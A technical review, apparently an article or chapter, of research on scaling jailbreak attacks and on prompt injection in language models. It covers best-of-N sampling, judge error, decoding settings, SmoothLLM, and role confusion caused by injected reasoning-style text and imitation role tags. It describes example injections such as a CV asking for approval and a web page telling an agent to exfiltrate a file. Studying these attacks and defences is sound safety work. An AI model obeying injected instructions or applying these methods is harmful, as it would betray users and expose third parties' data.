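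To support this explanation, Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset followed the predicted curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which happened later in larger subsets. If the exponential growth came from a minimum success rate shared by the whole population, adding requests should not keep delaying its start.

That is good evidence about these data, but it doesn't settle what happened in the experiments by Halder and colleagues. A strong adversarial string raises success rates generally, so the hardest request in a finite benchmark would dominate the results sooner. Both explanations therefore predict an earlier switch for stronger attacks and weaker models. Repeating the subset test with their adversarial strings would help distinguish the two. Biroli mostly varied prompts by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, and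 also ran a test that changed characters. He does not claim that the theory covers attacks like GCG that build on earlier steps.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measures the attacker's effort in computation instead of attempts. It describes success with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. This does not necessarily contradict the other curves, because the same amount of computation allows very different numbers of attempts in different attacks.

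### Searching for a better prompt or drawing more replies

An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on improving a prompt or on drawing more replies. Beyer and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem:

$$\max_{T,\,n_1,\ldots,n_T} \text{harm obtained} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t^{\text{search}} + n_t C_t^{\text{reply}}\right) \le B$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds of search, *nₜ* is the number of replies drawn in round *t*, the two *C* terms are the cost of each round and the cost of each reply, and *B* is the total budget. The harm obtained is the score of the most harmful reply.

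Replies turn out to be cheap. One round of search costs as much computation as 35 to 392 replies of 256 tokens, depending on the attack, and 92 for GCG. A GCG search of 250 rounds thus costs as much as 23,000 replies, yet the usual test draws only one reply at the end. The results of Beyer and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B show how much this wastes. The cost column uses their ratio of 92 to 1:

| Rounds of GCG | Replies drawn | ASR | Approximate cost, in replies |
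|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46% | 50 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 65% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 46% | 510 |
| 250 | 1 | 37% | 23,000 |
| 250 | 50 | 79% | 23,050 |

Fifty replies to the plain request succeeded more often than one reply after a full search, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The long search was still useful, since 50 replies after it did better than 1,000 without it. (The rates without a search come from a separate experiment on temperature, so the comparison is approximate.)

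Across the attacks and models they tested, Beyer and colleagues found that drawing more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, or matched the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation. An attacker would match the success of the usual attacks with the least computation by drawing 100 to 200 replies, and the best number was higher when the attacker sought more harmful replies. Drawing the replies at the end of the search or at stages along the way made little difference. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the gain may differ in size for larger ones.

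Sampling more replies per request also changed which model looked safer. After 250 rounds of GCG, a single reply was harmful for 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, at least one was harmful for 87% of requests to Gemma and 79% to Llama.

Sampling more replies to the same version of a prompt eventually brings diminishing returns, because a poor version stays poor however many replies the attacker draws. In Biroli's theory, a new reply at first helps the attacker about as much as a new version. Judging by values fitted to four chat models, the returns start to diminish after roughly two to fifteen replies per version.

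### When the judge makes mistakes

Repetition gives the judge more chances to be wrong as well. If a judge wrongly labels a harmless reply as harmful with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

This is the attacker's formula with *f* in place of *p*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1% would produce false successes on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. With 10,000 attempts, an error rate of 0.01% would produce false successes on 63% of requests. A judge that is accurate enough for single replies can therefore be useless for a large test. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge makes more errors on some requests than on others, and this would usually lower the share of requests with false successes.

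To see how much this matters, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without changing the wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. When they had sent each request once, none of their three judges had counted any success. After 100 replies, the results were:

| Judge | Requests counted as successful |
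|---|---|
| Absence of stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the reply is | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The 100% means only that every request received at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of these replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual review, which largely agreed with the strictest automatic judge, still suggests that many successes were real. The reviewer had no formal criteria, so 42% is a rough estimate. But a model that had seemed to refuse everything probably gave harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests without any adversarial prompt. This fits the evidence on shallow refusal, although the experiment tested only the model's replies, so it could not show what the parameters retained.

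Judge error also complicates the dispute over the curve. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while the other flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind human check of replies from one of the Qwen models, 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. On that model, the hardest request took over after about 100 attempts under the first judge but had not done so by 10,000 under the second. The forecasts worked with both judges, but the early switch to exponential growth mostly involved replies that a person would not call harmful.

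Judge errors can lower a measured success rate as well as raise it, depending on how the test handles them. Hughes and colleagues used a program that stopped working on a request once the judge reported a success. If a person later rejected the reply, the request counted as a failure, even though further attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why some of their curves flattened at large *N*.

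### Forecasting rare outputs across many users

A developer has to consider all the prompts that a model will receive, and not only repeated attempts at one request. If prompt *i* produces a harmful reply with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one such reply among *n* prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each prompt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, an attacker who sends a million prompts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have only a 0.1% chance of finding one that works.

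Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they occur. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt, even when the model's actual reply is harmless. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare values, they predict that the highest probability among *n* prompts, *Q*(*n*), follows

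$$-\log Q(n) = Cn^{-k}$$

for large *n*, where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

| Prompts | Highest probability of a harmful output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

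Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −log *Q* by a third. None of the 1,000 test prompts would be likely to produce a harmful reply if sent once, but according to the forecast, a much larger set would contain some that often do.

The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of focusing on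 the extreme ones.

A forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it can still distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a program can calculate without drawing any replies, but this misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 or more replies to each prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The highest probabilities often followed the predicted pattern here too, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

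The largest sets in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, but a popular model may receive billions of prompts. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's responses, and such attackers could find effective prompts much sooner than random sampling from that distribution would.

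## Would a model without randomness be safe?

Removing the randomness from a language model would not make it safe, because an attacker could still change which reply is the most probable. People often blame the weakness on models being "probabilistic", a word with at least three meanings. It can mean that a program picks each token at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. It can mean that the model has learned a distribution *P*(*y* | *x*), in which any part of the input *x* can affect the probability of any reply *y*, whether or not the program picks tokens at random. Or it can mean that the model learned from a finite sample of text and must extrapolate to input it has never seen.

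An adversarial prompt needs only a model whose output depends on its input. Randomness gives an attacker more opportunities, and gaps in the training data leave more weaknesses to find, but attacks can succeed without either.

### Attacking greedy decoding

With greedy decoding, the two-token model from the first section always writes the token with the higher logit, however small its lead. This stops prompts that leave "refuse" slightly ahead, which would sometimes succeed with sampling. But a prompt that puts "comply" ahead by 1 succeeds every time, compared with 73% of the time at temperature 1.

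Some attacks work even without randomness, when the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding). The gradient attacks of Geisler and colleagues succeeded 73% of the time on Llama 3 8B when only the greedy reply counted, and Best-of-N jailbreaking still worked at temperature 0. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) tried prompts from two existing attacks with greedy decoding. A version of GCG succeeded on 25% of requests to Llama 3.1, and TAP, which uses a language model to refine prompts, succeeded on 13% of those to Qwen 3.

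### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had shown years earlier that a model without randomness can still be fooled. A classifier computes a score for each label, such as "cat" or "dog", and reports the label with the highest score, with no randomness involved. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier report the wrong label. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

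One explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Raising or lowering every value by 0.01 at random typically moves the total by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who raises the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01 moves the total by 15.

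Another explanation is that classifiers pick up accidental patterns from a limited training sample. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that many of the patterns are real. They define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

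$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

For example, a faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.8 with the label. If an invisible change can lower that by 2, the average falls to −1.2 and the texture points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, even a fragile one.

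To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a standard classifier would mistake them for another class, then labelled them as that class. The images looked mislabelled to a person. Yet a classifier trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help identify each class. A larger sample of images would contain the same patterns. This also helps explain why one alteration often fools several models, since they are likely to learn similar fragile features.

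Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features do not explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one model and do not depend on any useful feature.

### Do these explanations apply to text?

They fit GCG's suffixes better than they fit other jailbreaks. Like alterations to images, these suffixes come from following gradients, look meaningless to people and sometimes transfer between models. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) presents evidence that the suffixes may contain features meaningful to the model.

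An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, however, so a classifier that labels it "dog" is wrong. Many jailbreaks, by contrast, change what the input means. A long dialogue in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests resembles text that continues with more agreement, so a model that continues it that way may be predicting the text well, even though its developer wanted something else.

Gaps in the training data also matter for text. The encoded requests that Wei and colleagues tested probably worked because safety training had not covered them, and broader training could fix that. But more data would not remove the weakness that Wolf and colleagues describe. A model that had learned the exact distribution of unlimited human writing would still have learned how harmful writers continue a text, and a prompt could still be evidence that one of them was writing.

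### What changing the decoding settings can do

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing the decoding settings could make open-weight models produce harmful replies without any adversarial prompt. They suggested that alignment training had been fitted too closely to the default settings. Such attacks now mainly affect open-weight models, since some providers no longer let customers change the settings.

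Lin and colleagues have since searched through possible replies instead of drawing them at random. Their program explores the openings that seem most likely to lead to harmful replies, and drops any reply less than a ten-thousandth as probable as a typical one of the same length. On Llama 3.1 8B with its default settings, which include top-p sampling, it found harmful replies to 24% of 128 requests. With top-k sampling it found them for over 90%, whether *k* was 5, 10 or 20.

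Top-k sampling can be riskier because, in the two-token example, it keeps "comply" for any *k* of at least 2, while top-p sampling can remove it altogether. This could explain much of the difference even if alignment training had not been fitted to the defaults. The 24% is a minimum, because the search on this model ran out of time on about 70% of requests. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would see a harmful reply, since the search looks for improbable ones.

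Training can make the settings matter much less. Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well even when something disturbs its internal activations. They found no harmful replies with the default settings, and harmful replies to only 2.3% of requests with top-k sampling.

Raising the temperature often helps an attacker, but the effect varies. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1, while other attacks followed different patterns. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that models based on Llama gave more harmful replies at higher temperatures, but found no discernible effect on those based on Mistral. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming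 for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), success rose with temperature for most of the models tested, though some were much more sensitive than others. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that temperature mattered more than top-p or top-k.

Results should vary somewhat, because a higher temperature makes compliance more likely only when refusal is more likely than compliance. Very high temperatures also make the replies incoherent. When Beyer and colleagues drew 1,000 replies to each plain request from Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate peaked near temperature 1 and then dropped sharply as coherence declined.

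### Why replies vary at temperature 0

A model can give different replies to the same request even at temperature 0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model classified each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, the classification changed between runs for 5–12% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 13–24% at temperature 1. The judge caused some of the changes at temperature 0, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model.

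*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, traced most of the variation in hosted models' output to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding has removed the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

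A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times. This usually doesn't change the reply. But if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks highest, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

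Thinking Machines sent a harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds, while the standard software took 26.

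This kind of variation helps an attacker far less than ordinary sampling does, because it can change the output only when the most likely tokens are nearly tied. But one refusal at temperature 0 still does not prove that the same prompt will always fail.

### What one greedy reply can hide

Many safety tests have used a single greedy reply to each request. In the two-token example, that reply is a refusal whether "comply" has a probability of 0.7% or 49%. If the finished product draws its replies at random, it will comply far more often in the second case.

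Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose drawing many replies and calculating an upper limit on the probability of a bad one. If *n* random replies contain no bad ones, the limit at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

At 95% confidence, one harmless sampled reply shows only that the probability of a harmful reply is below 95%. A hundred harmless samples lower that limit to 3%, and 1,024 lower it to 0.3%. A greedy reply is not a random draw, so it does not support even the limit from a single sample.

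One of their tests used a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The training appeared to have worked when the model replied greedily, but randomly sampled replies still contained correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. Scholten and colleagues also drew 1,024 replies to a harmful request from each of three other models, again without attacking them, and the average reply was more toxic than the greedy one in every case.

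Averaging over separate replies can also hide risks, because it does not show how the chance of a leak grows when someone keeps asking (*Leak@k*, 2025).

Greedy tests can also understate the risk from adversarial prompts. Lin and colleagues first tried prompts with greedy decoding, then searched for other replies to the same prompts. The share of prompts that could produce a harmful reply rose from 25% to 39% on Llama 3.1 and from 13% to 47% on Qwen 3. But a greedy test can overstate the risk too, since a prompt that gives "comply" a probability of 51% succeeds every time with greedy decoding and only about half the time with random draws.

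### Using randomness as a defence

Randomness can also hinder an attacker, who cannot plan for the defender's random changes. Randomized smoothing applies this idea to image classifiers. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and reports the most common label. A small change by the attacker barely alters the range of noisy images, so the label counts stay nearly the same.

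In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the leading label wins on a share *p* of noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. The guarantee covers every change below that size, however the attacker found it.

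Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to language models in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and gets a reply to each copy. A judge decides which replies are harmful, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

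Their guarantee assumes that an attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of its suffix change. If *a* is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and *a* = 0.8, this is 99.4%. With *a* = 0.2, it is only 3%, because voting strengthens whichever result is already more common. Unlike the guarantee for images, this one depends on how fragile the attack is, which the attacker can try to change.

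In tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. GCG suffixes optimized against a simplified version of the defence did no better. SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence also takes *N* times as much computation and makes ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by repairing the altered text.

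Making new random changes on every attempt also gives a persistent attacker new chances. If the defence has an independent 99.4% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that the assumption behind the guarantee rarely holds exactly. On Llama 2, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell gradually as more characters changed, and one fitted curve still put it at about 10% after ten changes. The paper therefore proposes a weaker guarantee that allows a small chance of success after *k* changes. The difference hardly matters for an attack this fragile, because if each altered copy fails 90% of the time, a vote among ten copies still stops more than 99.9% of attempts.

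It matters much more for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested SmoothLLM on six open-weight models with 100 such prompts, mostly from public sources. The average success rate was 13.3% without the defence and 15.2% with it. Four models had refused every prompt without the defence, so the result depends mainly on the other two. The rate rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1, a fall small enough to be chance. A role-play scenario usually still makes sense after a tenth of its characters change, so if it works without the defence, most of its altered copies are likely to work too and win the vote.

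## Why do models mistake data for instructions?

A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of tokens, so it has no separate channel for instructions. A program that queries a database can send its commands and its data separately, but a language model has to learn from examples which parts of its input to treat as instructions.

Role tags are meant to show the model where each part of its input came from. Before each message, the software that runs the model inserts a special token, a marker reserved for this purpose, followed by a word for the role, such as "user" or "tool". Outsiders cannot insert this token, because if a web page contains a string that looks like one, the software breaks the string into ordinary tokens. The input therefore always contains enough information to identify the source of each passage.

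But a role tag is also made of tokens, and it affects the output through the same attention mechanism as the rest of the text. Nothing in a standard transformer forces the model to obey the text after one tag and not the text after another. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) attributes the tags' authority to training. Developers deliberately train models to rank the roles, and ordinary chat logs strengthen that ranking because the assistant in them almost always follows the system prompt.

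### An instruction in a CV

Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to read ten CVs and recommend three candidates, and one CV includes a sentence asking the reader to approve the applicant. The assistant should treat this sentence as part of the CV. If it recommends the applicant because of the sentence, the CV has worked as an indirect prompt injection, an attack that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. It is indirect because the instruction comes from a third party's document rather than from the user.

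The assistant cannot solve the problem by ignoring the CV, because the CV is supposed to affect the recommendation. Ten years of relevant experience should make a recommendation more likely, but the request for approval should not. The model has to attribute that request to the CV and also decline to follow it. An injection can therefore succeed if the model attributes the request to the recruiter, or attributes it correctly but follows it anyway.

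### Training models to rank their instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed a ranking in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks web pages and other tool results. The researchers, all at OpenAI, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for such an example is

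$$L = -\log P(y^* \mid s, u, d')$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's request, *d*′ is a document with an added instruction, and *y*\* is the right answer for the document without it. For the CV, *y*\* would be the recommendation that the assistant would make if the sentence were missing.

A model trained only on conflicting instructions might learn to ignore users altogether. The researchers therefore also split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to give the same answer it would give to the whole request.

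This training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack missing from the training examples. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks.

Like other alignment training, this method only changes probabilities. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

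Later tests suggest that models differ widely in how much weight they give the system role. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. When given only one instruction from a pair, the models followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt gave one instruction and the user gave the other, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

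The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to separate the effect of the role from other influences. Compared with this setup, using the system prompt raised compliance by 45 percentage points on Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 29 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

Even irrelevant differences between messages can help a model tell them apart. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points, but a model that relied entirely on role tags would have gained nothing.

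### Measuring how a model represents roles

None of these results shows whether a model that follows the wrong instruction has mistaken its source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated this using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a token from the model's internal vector for it. Their probes gave each token a probability for each of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's final answer.

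The researchers trained the probes on passages of web text, putting each passage under all five tags in turn. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probes could learn only how the tags changed the internal vectors. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag usually sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have learned to recognise the style instead of the effect of the tag.

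They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening between a user and GPT-OSS-20B, first with correct tags, then with none, and finally with the whole conversation under a user tag. The table gives the average probability that the probes assigned to each passage's original role:

| Tags | Model's reasoning | User's messages | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
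| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tag on everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the probes still classified the reasoning as reasoning and gave the user role a probability of only 2%. If the tags had determined the readings, that row would have been close to 0%, 100% and 0%. The style of the reasoning had much the same effect on the internal vectors as a reasoning tag, although the probes had never been trained on text in that style.

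A larger test gave results similar to those from the single gardening conversation. Ye and colleagues put the users' messages from 200 conversations under a tool tag, as if they had come from a web page. On four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%, and never gave the tool role more than 20%. The tags had some effect, since the readings for the user role were 84–99.7% with correct tags.

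For the system role, position mattered most. On GPT-OSS-20B, a correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation scored only about 5% as system text, while untagged text at the very beginning scored nearly 100%.

### Does confusion about roles explain successful attacks?

Ye and colleagues next tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. When the researchers added text that imitated a model's reasoning and argued for complying, the average success rate rose to about 61%. When they reworded that text to keep the argument but not the style of a model's reasoning, the rate fell to 10%.

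Plainly irrelevant arguments succeeded about as often (60%) as plausible ones (63%). This fits the idea that the models treated the added text as their own earlier conclusions, since they would have had good reason to reject irrelevant ones from a user.

The probes supported this explanation on GPT-OSS-20B. The average reasoning probability was 79% for the imitation, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the reworded version. Across all 626 attempts with the two versions, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. However, half of these attempts used the reworded text, so much of this trend may reflect the difference between the two versions.

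A test on an agent, again running on GPT-OSS-20B, covered a wider range of readings. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but tried 212 versions of the text around it. They measured the probability of the user role over only the words of the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest readings to 70% in the group with the highest.

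The text around the command sometimes indicated a role for it, which could have affected the agent in other ways. When Ye and colleagues controlled for the indicated role, the probe's reading still predicted success. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the user reading multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (an increase of 0.6 in log-odds). The reading predicts the outcome before the agent responds, but this result covers only one command on one model.

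### What the probes can and cannot show

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that really has that role. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that style strongly affects a representation of roles, and that this representation predicts behaviour. A probe must divide a total probability of 100% among the roles it was trained to identify, so a high reading for "user" doesn't show that the model has lost the information in the tool tag. That information could affect other parts of the internal vector.

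The experiments also changed the text instead of changing the internal vectors directly, so they show that style affects both the probe's reading and the attack's success, but not that what the probe measures causes the attack to succeed. A study of Llama 3.1 8B by Balp-Straffon and colleagues shows why this distinction matters. A probe predicted with 97% accuracy whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording of the prompts. They then added directions like those the probes use to the model's internal vectors to see whether its behaviour would change.

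On four of the conflicts, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to only 16%. The average of four other directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. So an accurate probe can find a direction that has little effect on what the model does.

### Do newer models rely on style alone?

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models also rely on structure, meaning whatever appears to mark the boundaries between messages. They combined text that sounded like a user with imitations of role tags and placed both in tool results. Models refuse some requests whoever makes them, so the researchers compared the results with how often each model did the same tasks when the user really asked:

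| Model | Did the task for the user | Did the task for the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |

On four of the six models, the injected request worked almost as often as a real one, or slightly more often. The test favored the attacker because the software passed on the injected text unchanged. With the benchmark's usual formatting of tool results, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 at 87% of the rate for real requests, but it failed on Claude Opus 5. It reached 84% on Claude Opus 5 when the researchers changed the format and adapted the attack.

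To separate the two cues, Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations in which only one cue was misleading and asked whether a particular passage had come from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever led Gemini 3.6 Flash to the wrong answer, but imitation tags did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation tags. Style is therefore not the stronger cue in every model, though the results from the four open-weight models might suggest that it is.

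### Could better training fix this?

A transformer can in principle track roles correctly. Edelman and colleagues prove this by constructing a small one with two layers. To find out who sent the latest message, its second layer attends almost entirely to the position *j* with the highest score:

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

Here *n* is 1 for the word "user" or "tool" and 0 for other words. The two *s* terms are close to 1 if the token just before is a real special token or an imitation of one, and close to 0 otherwise. The constant κ gives more weight to recent tokens, β sets the weight of the tags, and η sets how much an imitation counts.

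Suppose that κ is 12 and β is 2,400, and that a tool result contains an imitation of a user tag:

| Role word | Score if η = 0 | Score if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "tool" at position 20, after a real special token | 5,040 | 5,040 |
| "user" at position 60, after an imitation | 3,120 | 5,520 |

The network correctly attributes the text to the tool when η = 0, but attributes the text after the imitation to the user when η = 1. If no training conversation contains an imitation, the term with η is always zero in training, so both networks give identical outputs and have the same training loss. Minimising the loss therefore cannot favour the correct network.

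Small trained networks followed this pattern. After ordinary training on conversations, they judged roles by content. Further training against misleading content taught them to resist it, but they began to accept imitation tags, which they had resisted before. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that both kinds of attack had misled completely. Training against imitation tags gave it no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content helped slightly with a few imitation tags, but not with imitations of Qwen's own tags.

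Training on both cues would probably help, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist these particular attacks entirely. But they doubt that more examples would guarantee a correct rule, because the model could again learn a shortcut that works on every example it has seen. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out a five-level hierarchy, but adding levels does not solve this problem either, because a model can apply any hierarchy correctly only if it identifies the source of the text correctly.

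### Separate encodings for instructions and data

Another approach is to mark every token with its source, so that the model doesn't have to infer the source from a tag that may be thousands of tokens away. In a standard model, the word "approve" gets the same input vector whether the recruiter or the applicant wrote it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each word two vectors, one for instructions and one for data.

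The method creates the data version of a token by splitting its vector into pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the data versions of two tokens are as similar to each other as the originals are. The software chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so nothing written in a CV can turn the rotation off.

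The researchers converted six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. They compared them with standard models that had the same fine-tuning and used special tokens to mark instructions and data. A separation score measures how often a model follows an instruction in the instruction part of its input but not in the data part. The method raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little change in usefulness overall. Average attack success rates on four tests of indirect injection also fell:

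| Test | Standard model | Separate encodings |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
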